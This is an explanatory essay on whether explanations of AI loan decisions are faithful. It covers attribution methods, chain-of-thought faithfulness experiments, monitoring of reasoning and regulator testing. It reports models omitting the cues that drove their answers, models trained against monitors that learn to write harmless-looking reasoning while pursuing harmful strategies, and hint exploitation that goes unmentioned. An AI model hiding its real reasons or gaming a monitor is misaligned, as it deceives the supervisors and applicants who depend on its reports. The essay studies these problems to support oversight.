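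*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would make a compliance department's work easier. But agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since the methods can all give attributions of 1/2 and 1/2 without showing the applicant what to change.

### The impossibility theorems

In the same year as the disagreement study, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular attributions may say nothing about a model's behaviour near the file in question. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

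- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model merely adds up a separate effect for each input, each attribution depends only on that input's own effect.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a line from the baseline to the file.

Suppose a user wants to find out from an attribution whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of getting this right when the true answer is "lower" and "raise", respectively, for whichever model is hardest to judge. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets a half for each, so the two add up to 1. The theorem states that for any way of reading a complete and linear attribution,

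$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

For example, suppose a loan applicant has a debt ratio of 48% and a 70% risk of refusal. An otherwise identical comparison case has a ratio of 30% and a 20% risk, so the debt ratio gets an attribution of 50 percentage points. In one model, the risk falls steadily as the ratio drops from 48% to 30%. In another, it first climbs to 80% at a ratio of 45% and then falls. The attribution is the same in both, but paying off a little debt lowers the applicant's risk in the first model and raises it in the second.

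The theorem requires two assumptions. The baseline must include cases outside the range of changes the user cares about, as it does here. The model must also come from a class flexible enough to bend like this, which includes neural networks of reasonable size. Bilodeau and colleagues consider both assumptions mild, which seems right for neural networks.

A worst-case theorem might matter little for the models people train in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals, and tested whether the attributions predicted how the output changed when they changed an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably, and no method did well on images.

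The theorem does not rule out correct attributions for linear models, and gradients remain accurate for small enough changes. It also does not apply to a user who runs the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to find out, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten inputs, provided its output cannot jump too suddenly. A bank that wants to know the effect of one change, such as deleting a missed payment, needs far fewer runs.

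### Where the methods stand in 2026

More recently, researchers have mostly stopped looking for a single correct attribution method. Sarpong and Commey (2026) review 105 works in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every such method rests on assumptions that its users should report. They propose a ten-item checklist for this. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely has a neutral baseline, so using zero, the mean or the median as the baseline can fundamentally change the attributions.

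For Shapley values, Sarpong and Commey often find that the choice of *v* matters most. Suppose a model refuses everyone with a missed payment and ignores debt, and that half the applicants in past files had both problems and half had neither. If missing facts are drawn from past files regardless of the known facts, then for an applicant with both problems, the missed payment gets 1/2 and high debt gets 0. If they are drawn only from files that match the known facts, high debt always comes with a missed payment, so each gets 1/4, even though the model ignores debt.

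A supervisor who asks what the model used should therefore want the version that ignores the links between facts. But that version may require the model to evaluate files that could not exist, such as one for a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP as the version that accounts for the links, then assume independent inputs to simplify the calculation, so a supervisor cannot tell from the name alone which version a bank used.

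Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a more disturbing example. Their model has two yes-or-no inputs, here called A and B. If A is "yes", the output is always 1. If A is "no", the output is −0.5 when B is "no" and 1.5 when B is "yes". When both inputs are "yes", B is irrelevant as long as A stays the same. But measured against the average of all four cases, A gets a SHAP value of 0 and B gets 0.25. A gets 0 because learning A raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if B is unknown and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if B is known, and the two changes cancel out.

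These values correctly divide the difference between 1 and 0.75, but they mislead anyone who takes 0 to mean "no effect". Létoffé and colleagues want to replace SHAP's choice of *v* with one based on logic. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs whose values together guarantee the output, with none that could be left out. A contrastive explanation is a similarly minimal set of inputs whose values can be changed to change the output. These explanations do distinguish the two loan rules. Under the "or" rule, each fact alone guarantees the refusal, and both must change to reverse it. Under the "and" rule, only the two facts together guarantee the refusal, and changing either one reverses it. Software can check such guarantees for a decision tree by going through its branches, but nobody can check every text that a language model might receive.

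When inputs carry nearly the same information, as total debt and monthly debt payments do, several models may predict equally well while relying on different inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this case no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful to each model, stay stable from one model to the next and still rank every input. If a bank retrains its credit model every year, identical applicants in different years could therefore get different main reasons for a refusal, even if the decisions hardly change. The paper includes a template for disclosing this instability.

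### How researchers measure faithfulness

A common test of an explanation is to delete the inputs it ranks highest and see whether the decision changes, but this gives the model an unfamiliar kind of file, one with missing data. If the bank blanks out the debt ratio, the model may refuse the application because the file is incomplete. Deleting one input at a time also fails under the "or" rule. Either fact alone is enough for the decision, so deleting one changes nothing, and a correct statement that both contributed would look false.

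Researchers can instead retrain the model without the highly ranked inputs and see whether it gets worse. This avoids the strange files, but it tests a different model, which may have learned to use monthly payments in place of total debt. Krishna and colleagues also point out that people often use post-hoc explanations when they have no access to the model, and the bank could not retrain a language model it rents.

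Researchers can also plant a known rule in a model and check whether the explanation recovers it. Plunkett and colleagues did something similar when they trained language models to have particular preferences. For attributions, knowing the rule is not always enough to determine the right answer. Under the "or" rule, researchers would still have to decide whether it is 1/2 for each fact, 0 for each, or "both together", and a method would score well if it matched their decision. The rules that real models follow are also not known in advance, and a method that recovers a simple planted rule may not work on those models.

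Agreement with interventions is the measure closest to a supervisor's concerns. In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 copies of each case, shifted one input by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and checked whether the attribution had predicted the effect. The result depends on the size of the shifts and misses effects that appear only when several inputs change together. Once a bank has made these runs, it already knows the input's effect and no longer needs the attribution. The measure is therefore most useful for checking an attribution method that takes little compute on a few hundred files before applying it to a hundred thousand.

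These tests can disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. A claim that an explanation is "95% faithful" therefore means little unless the bank says which test produced the number.

### From a credit score to an agent

Attributions suit a conventional credit score fairly well. The model has perhaps 20 inputs with fixed meanings and returns one number, which is always the same for the same inputs. Running it takes very little compute, and an average or barely approved applicant is a sensible comparison case.

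The bank's agent reads thousands of words. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values average over all 2ᵖ combinations of *p* inputs. Four inputs have 16 combinations, 20 have about a million, and for a file of 1,000 words the number of combinations has 302 digits. Software can estimate the values from a sample of combinations, but most of the sampled texts would be gibberish, with half the words missing.

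The bank could treat each document as one input. Ten documents can be included or left out in 1,024 combinations. Because the agent's decisions vary between runs, testing each combination a hundred times would take 102,400 runs to explain one refusal. The bank might then learn only that the credit report mattered most, which the supervisor had probably already guessed.

Text also often repeats the same information. If the missed payment appears in the credit report, a bank statement and the applicant's own letter, deleting one mention leaves two others. As with the "or" rule, testing one passage at a time could suggest that the payment did not affect the decision.

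Because the agent works in many steps, the bank must also choose whether to keep the agent's earlier reasoning when it tests a change to the file. Suppose the agent writes "the missed payment is a concern" in its chain of thought before refusing. If the bank deletes the payment from the credit report but keeps that reasoning, the agent may still refuse because it reads its own sentence about the payment. If the agent instead starts again from the changed file, the test captures the payment's whole effect, but the agent may request different documents, which could themselves affect the decision. Starting again seems better for finding what caused the refusal, and the bank did this in its reruns.

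The evidence on text is discouraging even for systems that are not agents. Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods on a small network that sorted news sentences by topic. The sentences averaged about 44 words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the 11 words rated most important had the same rank in both explanations.

*Shapley in Context* (2026) extends Shapley values to financial language. It replaces a word such as "strong" with its counterpart in a baseline text, which avoids the gap that deleting the word would leave. Someone then has to choose a neutral baseline. For "strong demand", it could be "average demand" or "weak demand", and the attribution would differ. This method is reasonable for a sentence in an earnings report, but it would be much harder to write a neutral version of a whole loan file and of every document the agent might request.

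### When an attribution is exact

Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that most of the failures come from vague questions. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee give an exact formula. An input's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If each missed payment adds 2 points to a score and the average applicant has missed 0.5 payments, the attribution for an applicant who has missed one payment is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 point.

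A narrow question can have a precise answer for the bank's agent too. Suppose the bank asks only about the debt ratio and the missed payment, and compares the applicant with an otherwise identical one who has a ratio of 40% and no missed payment. It needs four sets of runs, three of which it already has:

| Missed payment | Debt ratio | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48% | 97 |
| Yes | 40% | 95 |
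| No | 48% | 10 |
| No | 40% | 5 |

Adding the missed payment raises the number of refusals by 90 if the debt ratio is 40% and by 87 if it is 48%, so its Shapley value is the average, 88.5. Adding the higher ratio raises refusals by 5 without the missed payment and by 2 with it, so its value is 3.5. The two values add up to 92, the difference between 97 refusals with both changes and 5 with neither. With a hundred runs in each set, the typical sampling error in each value is a little over two points, so the bank can be confident that the missed payment had an effect but not that the debt ratio did.

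The table is more informative than the two Shapley values because it also shows that removing the missed payment would usually have been enough for an approval. The bank can send the supervisor the table when there are only two facts, but with ten it would have to summarise. It should then state which output it explained, what it compared the applicant with, how it filled in the missing facts and how many runs it made.

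## Are a model's own written reasons faithful?

The bank needed 400 runs of the agent to measure the effects of two facts. The agent's own reasons take far fewer runs to collect, because some are already in the log and one more run will produce others. How much weight to give them depends partly on when the agent wrote them.

### Before or after the decision

The agent writes its chain of thought before it decides, so this text may help cause the refusal. Reasons it writes months later, when the supervisor asks, cannot have caused the refusal, but they may still be accurate, just as an investigator's report on a crash can be.

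When a supervisor questions the agent, the reasons it gives are written after the decision. The sample reply puts them in the field "reasons stated on request". To see text that could have influenced the decision, the supervisor has to request the original chain of thought from the log. The refusal letter can't replace it, because the agent wrote the letter after deciding, and neither can a summary of the reasoning, even if that is all the provider passes on.

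A model can also write its reasoning before a decision without that reasoning causing the decision. It may already be likely to refuse when it starts writing, and then produce reasons that support refusing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for reasons can also change the decision. A bank that tells its agent to justify each refusal in advance may therefore get different refusals.

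### The hint experiment

Researchers often test a chain of thought by planting a cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases where the model switched to C, since the cue presumably caused the switch.
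4. They count how often the reasoning in these cases mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the options in the prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the arrangement and instead contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

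*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a cue in the prompt changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, the newest from early 2026. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to model size.

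How often models acknowledged a cue depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. This is worrying for a bank, because a note in the applicant's file that the bank refused her last year may influence the agent in much the same way without the agent mentioning it.

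Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but final answers are usually short and may just leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a supervisor who reads only the refusal letter will miss influences recorded in the log.

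### Why the rates vary so much

Three studies have measured how often DeepSeek-R1 mentions the cue. Chen and colleagues found that it did so 39% of the time, Young found 74.8%, and Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59%. Chua and Evans also tested a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training, which mentioned the cue only 7% of the time. Young thinks the difference from Chen and colleagues' figure is probably due to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

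The measured rate of faithfulness depends heavily on how faithfulness is defined. Young classified the same 10,276 cases by two methods. In the first, he accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases as faithful and sent the rest to a panel of language models. In the second, he had Claude Sonnet 4 judge in every case whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The overall rate was 82.6% by the first method and 69.7% by the second. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked highest of the 12 models by the first method, with 98.9%, but seventh by the second, with 68.3%.

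Suppose the agent lists "one missed payment, debt ratio 48%" among the facts, then argues for a refusal on the debt ratio alone. A phrase search would find the missed payment, but a supervisor should not count it as a stated reason, because the agent only listed it as a fact.

A model can give different answers to the same question by chance, so some of the switches would have happened without the cue. When the reasoning in those cases leaves out the cue, the experiment wrongly counts it as unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that tests of faithfulness should account for this variation instead of relying on single runs.

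Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Any short text leaves out most of a model's computation, and written reasoning can describe some real causes while omitting the hint. In some models, more than half of the reasoning texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

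This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning false, but it is less help to a lender. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that, under the official commentary on Regulation B, a US lender that uses credit scoring may not omit any principal reason for a refusal. Without this rule, a lender could disclose an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic such as race.

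Zaman and Srivastava also found that models mention cues much more often when they can use more computation to answer. A bank could use more computation by running the file several times. If each run has a 25% chance of mentioning the missed payment, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten runs mentions it is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Reading ten new chains of thought could therefore reveal a possible influence that the original left out, but the bank would still have to test whether it affected the decision.

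A planted cue is also rather artificial, since real loan files don't contain hints like the Stanford professor's note. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for influences that nobody planted. In one of its tests, a model acts as a loan officer and decides 2,500 synthetic applications. The method reports a characteristic as a hidden bias if it has a statistically significant effect on the decisions and the model's reasoning does not mention it. Unlike the hint experiment, this method could help a bank find out which facts its agent uses without mentioning them.

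### Editing the reasoning

The hint experiment can show that the reasoning omitted a cause, but not whether the stated reasons affected the answer. To test this, researchers change the reasoning but keep the question the same. They might insert a mistake, rephrase the reasoning, or cut it off halfway and make the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same after a drastic change, the model probably did not depend on that text.

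*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) examined how much the written reasoning of Claude models affected their answers. According to Young, the paper found that the effect varied substantially between tasks.

The bank could take the agent's chain of thought from the log, cut it off just before the decision, change "48%, above the limit" to "41%, within the limit", and let the agent continue from there. If the agent still refused almost every time, its sentence about the debt ratio had little effect on the refusal. The bank can do this only if the provider's software accepts edited reasoning.

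The results can be hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that works out √144 and still answers 12 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12". The deleted step could have contributed the first time, because the model may have several ways to reach the answer and use another when one is blocked. A model may also notice an inserted mistake and correct it using the original question.

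Models sometimes correct mistakes in their written reasoning without noting the correction. Barez and colleagues describe one that calculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 when adding up the sides. Someone who followed the written steps would have got a different answer, so the model must have obtained the 13 in a way the text does not show. They also cite experiments in which models solved more problems when given meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. Extra text may therefore help a model partly by giving it more computation, regardless of what the words mean.

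Suppose instead that changing the debt ratio in the agent's reasoning does reverse the decision. The sentence about debt then mattered, but the model may have written it because of the missed payment. In that case, the payment was the original cause of the refusal, and the reasoning passed the test without mentioning it. Barez and colleagues therefore consider reasoning that affects the answer better than reasoning that does not, but they do not call it faithful.

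### Comparing effects with stated reasons

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure both what influenced a model's answers and what its explanations cited as influences. In their first example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

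Their method gives each fact in a question two scores. To find the causal effect of a fact *C*, another language model rewrites the question *x* with a different value for *C*, giving *x′*. The effect is the average over all such rewritten questions of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x')\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)=\sum_{y}P(y\mid x')\ln\frac{P(y\mid x')}{P(y\mid x)}$$

Here *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*. The result is zero if the change doesn't affect these probabilities and grows as they shift. The other score is the share of explanations, across the original and rewritten questions, that present the fact as an influence on the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores over all the facts in the question, and ranges from −1 to 1.

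The bank can calculate the effects from its reruns. The original file led to 97 refusals in 100 runs, and the file without the missed payment led to 10. The effect of the payment is therefore 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.97) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.03), or about 2.83. Suppose the agent's stated reasons were as follows, and that changing how long the applicant had been in her job made no difference:

| Fact | Causal effect | Share of explanations that cite it |
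|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 2.83 | 10% |
| Debt ratio | 0.006 | 95% |
| Time in current job | 0 | 5% |

The correlation is about −0.46, so the agent's explanations are misleading about what mattered. The table is more useful than the score because it shows that the agent cites the debt ratio and leaves out the missed payment.

The score can also be too high, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the numbers. If the agent cited the missed payment in 12% of its explanations and the other two facts in 10% each, the correlation would be almost exactly 1, even though the agent left out the real cause 88% of the time.

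Matton and colleagues tested the faithfulness of three models' explanations on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 on the bias questions and 0.50 on the medical ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62 and 0.30, and GPT-4o scored 0.56 and 0.34. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, scored highest on both sets, but with so few questions the margins of error overlap widely, and all three models are now old.

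The individual cases are more convincing than the averages. One question described a student who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and asked how to manage her condition long term. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other fact in the question, with an effect of 0.32. Claude's explanations never mentioned it and always cited her vital signs. These are a respectable reason for a doctor to give, as a debt ratio is for a lender, but they had an effect of only 0.07.

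### Can a reader predict the next decision?

Researchers can test the reasons a model gives after a decision by checking whether they help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability. A good explanation should allow predictions about many other inputs, and those predictions should be right. Editing the reasons can't test them, because they had no effect on the decision.

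By this standard, the bank's reruns are evidence that the missed payment, not the debt ratio, explains the decision. "We considered all your circumstances" fails for a different reason, because it gives the reader no way to predict what the model would decide in another case.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made yes-or-no decisions about people described by a few facts, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Five other models then predicted its decisions on cases that differed in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

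$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, if readers predict 70% of the decisions correctly without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. The models in the study scored between 11% and 36.5%, so their explanations contained some information about how they decided.

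To test whether the explanations helped simply because they were sensible, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the substitutes 31.7%. Models' own explanations did better in all five families, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the substitutes provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so readers could have learned most of what they did from another model's explanation.

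Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men, though a supervisor who had accepted that principle would have expected it to drive on.

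Mayne and colleagues tested explanations given before and after the answer, so their results are not limited to reasons given afterwards. Their readers were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used human readers as well, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

Decisions about heart disease are probably a favourable case, since the textbook reason will often be the real one and a sensible guess does well. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, deliberately collected unexpected behaviour, mostly using prompts from real conversations. An AI agent picked out surprising responses and edited the prompts to find out what had caused them. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from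 "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently misled the model. The researchers also gave another model three tools for reading the studied model's activations, but none helped it predict the effects of such edits better than it could from the transcript alone.

A supervisor will probably see both routine refusals and ones that look strange. The results of Mayne and colleagues suggest that the agent's explanations may be a fair guide to the routine refusals. Those results are weaker evidence about the strange-looking ones, which a supervisor is more likely to ask about.

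### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of how a model works. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. One reason they give for doubt is that a language model processes many things in parallel, while text presents them one after another, so a chain of thought can describe at most one of several routes to an answer. They acknowledge that much of their evidence for this comes from small models.

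The AI evaluation organisation METR replied to this line of research in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next word. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to carry intermediate results forward, which it can do by writing them down. The written reasoning should therefore contain information about any behaviour the model could not manage without it.

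METR tested this with mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It then added clues to the answers, so that a correct answer almost certainly meant the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others were harder, such as an email saying that the answer was 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser. METR also checked whether the model could work out each clue without writing anything first. The model could do this for the three clues METR had copied from earlier tests at Anthropic.

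When models could not use a clue without written reasoning, that reasoning almost always showed their steps or mentioned the clue. METR found only three possible exceptions in 21,272 such runs. But METR was using a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a model that claimed to have seen the calculation in a dream would count as faithful if it then carried out the calculation correctly. When METR required models to say that they were using a clue, they were not reliably faithful even on hard clues.

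METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning and judge whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the solver had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the cases where it had not. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when the behaviour is rare. If 100 of 10,000 loan files involved improper reasoning, a detector with these error rates would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others.

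These claims conflict less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues say that nobody should rely on a chain of thought without further checks, and they still value it for communication and debugging. METR accepts that a chain of thought can omit or misstate things, and claims only that it reveals complicated reasoning. At the bank, much depends on which part of the agent's work the supervisor is asking about:

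| What the agent does | Does it need to write this down? | What the chain of thought may show |
|---|---|---|
| Works out a debt ratio from six bank statements | Probably | The steps, including any mistake |
| Plans how to hide an earlier error from the supervisor | Probably | Signs of the plan |
| Compares 48% with a limit of 45% | No | The comparison, whether or not it decided the case |
| Leans towards refusal because of a missed payment or a foreign name | No | Possibly nothing |

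The last row matters most in the applicant's case. A model can take in a missed payment as easily as a professor's opinion, so METR's argument doesn't assure us that the chain of thought will mention it. METR's detector caught 99% of cases with trivial clues, but those runs involved problems that the model could not solve without the clue. A right answer that appears suddenly can reveal that the model used a clue, but a refusal with a respectable reason attached would not stand out in the same way.

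METR tested models from 2025 and needed a rather unnatural prompt to make them use the clues consistently. METR's argument also covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing anything down. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than before.

### Rewarding reasons that look good

Training can make written reasons less faithful even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a provider trains a lending agent by giving it one point for the right decision and another for reasons that a grader approves. In two practice runs, the agent refuses the same applicant because of a missed payment. In one run it says so and earns only the first point, because the lending policy does not allow a refusal for a single missed payment. In the other it cites her debt ratio and earns both points. Training then makes the agent more likely to write about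 debt ratios, but does little to stop missed payments from influencing its decisions, because the agent got the point for refusing in both runs.

According to Barez and colleagues, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI similarly found in 2025 that models rewarded for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies. Chua and Evans suggest that a milder form of this pressure is common. Developers often train models with a reward model, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Chua and Evans found evidence that this training makes responses less faithful, which may help explain why the models without reasoning training did so badly in their hint tests.

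Rewarding only the final answer does not guarantee faithful reasoning either. Chen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning (training by reward) in settings where a hint let them score well without solving the task. According to Young, the models learned to exploit the hints more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

A supervisor that scored structured accounts could create the same pressure without training any model. Suppose it scores each bank's accounts for clarity and consistency with the bank's lending policy, and inspects the banks with the lowest scores. A bank might try ten sets of instructions for its agent and keep the set that produces the highest-scoring accounts. That set will probably tell the agent to cite the policy, which can raise the bank's score without changing the agent's decisions. If enough banks want accounts that score well, providers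 have a reason to train their models to write them.

The supervisor could instead score accounts on how well they predict what the agent does when someone changes the file. An account that named the missed payment would then score better than one that named the debt ratio. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a related task, predicting whether a given edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. The models improved on new kinds of prompts and on the hint test, which they had not trained on. Training them to give open-ended explanations, which is closer to what a supervisor wants, had mixed results.

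Even this kind of scoring could reward the wrong thing if banks know what the test will be. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts (2026) that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. A supervisor would therefore need to vary the changes it makes to the files. It could also read the original chains of thought without scoring them, which would give banks less reason to make their agents write for the supervisor, though a bank that could be fined for what its logs contain would still have some reason to do so.

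## Can a regulator check the explanation it is given?

A supervisor needs test results to score an explanation by how well it predicts the agent's behaviour, and so far the bank has run all the tests. The bank has a stake in the outcome, because blaming the debt ratio will probably end the inquiry, while blaming the missed payment means admitting that its agent departed from the lending policy.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, separate cooperative from adversarial uses of explanations. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to notice the tool's mistakes, so it has good reason to explain the outputs well. A bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it gains from giving one the applicant cannot contest. People who deal with each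 other for years have some protection, because anyone caught giving false reasons loses trust. An applicant who asks once lacks this protection. A supervisor deals with the bank for years, but that helps only if the supervisor can tell when the bank has misled it.

### Why one reply cannot settle the question

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the bank's position to that of a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. This is illegal, so the bouncer gives one man a false reason, that he is wearing the wrong shoes. The man can check that he is wearing those shoes, but not whether the bouncer turns away everyone who wears them.

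The formal version divides the facts in a file into those the bank is willing to cite, $x_l$, and those it would rather hide, $x_d$. The real rule *C* may use both, and its decision on this applicant is $y = C(x_l, x_d)$. A harmless rule *C′* uses only $x_l$, and the bank can cite it whenever

$$C'(x_l) = y$$

The condition concerns only one file, so such a rule always exists. Half of all harmless rules satisfy it, because every rule that refuses this applicant has an exact opposite that approves her.

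Suppose the bank is willing to cite three yes-or-no facts: a debt ratio above 45%, less than a year in the current job, and a short credit history. These facts sort files into 2³ = 8 kinds. A rule refuses or approves each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and 128 of them refuse the applicant. Most of those 128 are absurd, but they include "refuse anyone with a debt ratio above 45%", which sounds sensible. The supervisor can confirm that her ratio is 48% and that the agent refused her, but both would be true even if the agent had never considered the ratio.

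### An honest bank can still choose its reason

The bank may be able to choose a favorable explanation without saying anything false. On a standard dataset of German loan applicants, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank could give an applicant the one involving her income and omit the one involving her age. It can also choose the explanation method, its settings and the comparison cases. Researchers have also shown that explanation methods can be made to mislead.

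The explanation also depends on the choice of model. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on the same diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP explained the same prediction differently for each. On breast cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. This is convincing for a general question, such as how much each fact contributed, but not for a narrow one that the bank answers by rerunning the model, such as whether deleting the missed payment makes approval more likely.

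They also argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. A supervisor looking for discrimination should probably do this. The bank's explanations are still useful, because they suggest what to test and show whether the bank can be trusted on other matters. They may also be the only explanations the applicant receives.

### Asking again with different files

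If two files agree on every fact the bank is willing to cite but receive different decisions, those facts can't fully explain the decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call such files an incoherent pair. They prove that a rule using hidden facts always produces at least one such pair, and that a rule using only facts the bank would cite never does. A regulator who submitted every possible file would therefore always detect a hidden rule, but even 20 yes-or-no facts allow about a million files.

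With fewer queries, success depends on how often the hidden facts change the decision. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German data and treated four facts as hidden: age, employment, foreign status, and a combined entry for sex and marital status. They then replaced these facts in one person's file with another person's. Replacing all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, and replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

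Le Merrer and Trédan calculate that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case, and 2,555 in the second, to be 99% sure of finding a discrepancy. If the pairs are independent draws, the usual formula gives lower numbers, about 106 and 1,700. A supervisor could check that many pairs, but an applicant probably could not, since a company can block a user who sends too many queries.

The bank's agent decides partly by random sampling, so a single incoherent pair proves nothing about it. The supervisor has to compare refusal rates over many pairs, as in the tests with matched applications.

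Queries can also test whether the stated reason predicts the agent's decisions on changed files. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from forward simulation, in which someone predicts a model's output from the original input and the explanation. Forward simulation is too easy for a loan refusal, because the reason for refusal reveals the decision. Predicting decisions on changed files is harder, and the debt ratio explanation fails that test because the agent still refused the applicant when the ratio was changed to 40%.

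The supervisor should write down such predictions before seeing the results, since almost any vague reason can be made to fit them afterwards. The changed files should also resemble real ones, which is why Mayne and colleagues took theirs from existing data instead of inventing the changes.

Predicting the agent's decisions without the bank's account is also worthwhile, because the account may make the predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues gave five models the explanations that two Qwen models had written of their own unusual behaviour. The explanations did not help the five models predict what the Qwen models would do next. After training, the Qwen models' explanations helped the weaker of the five models but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

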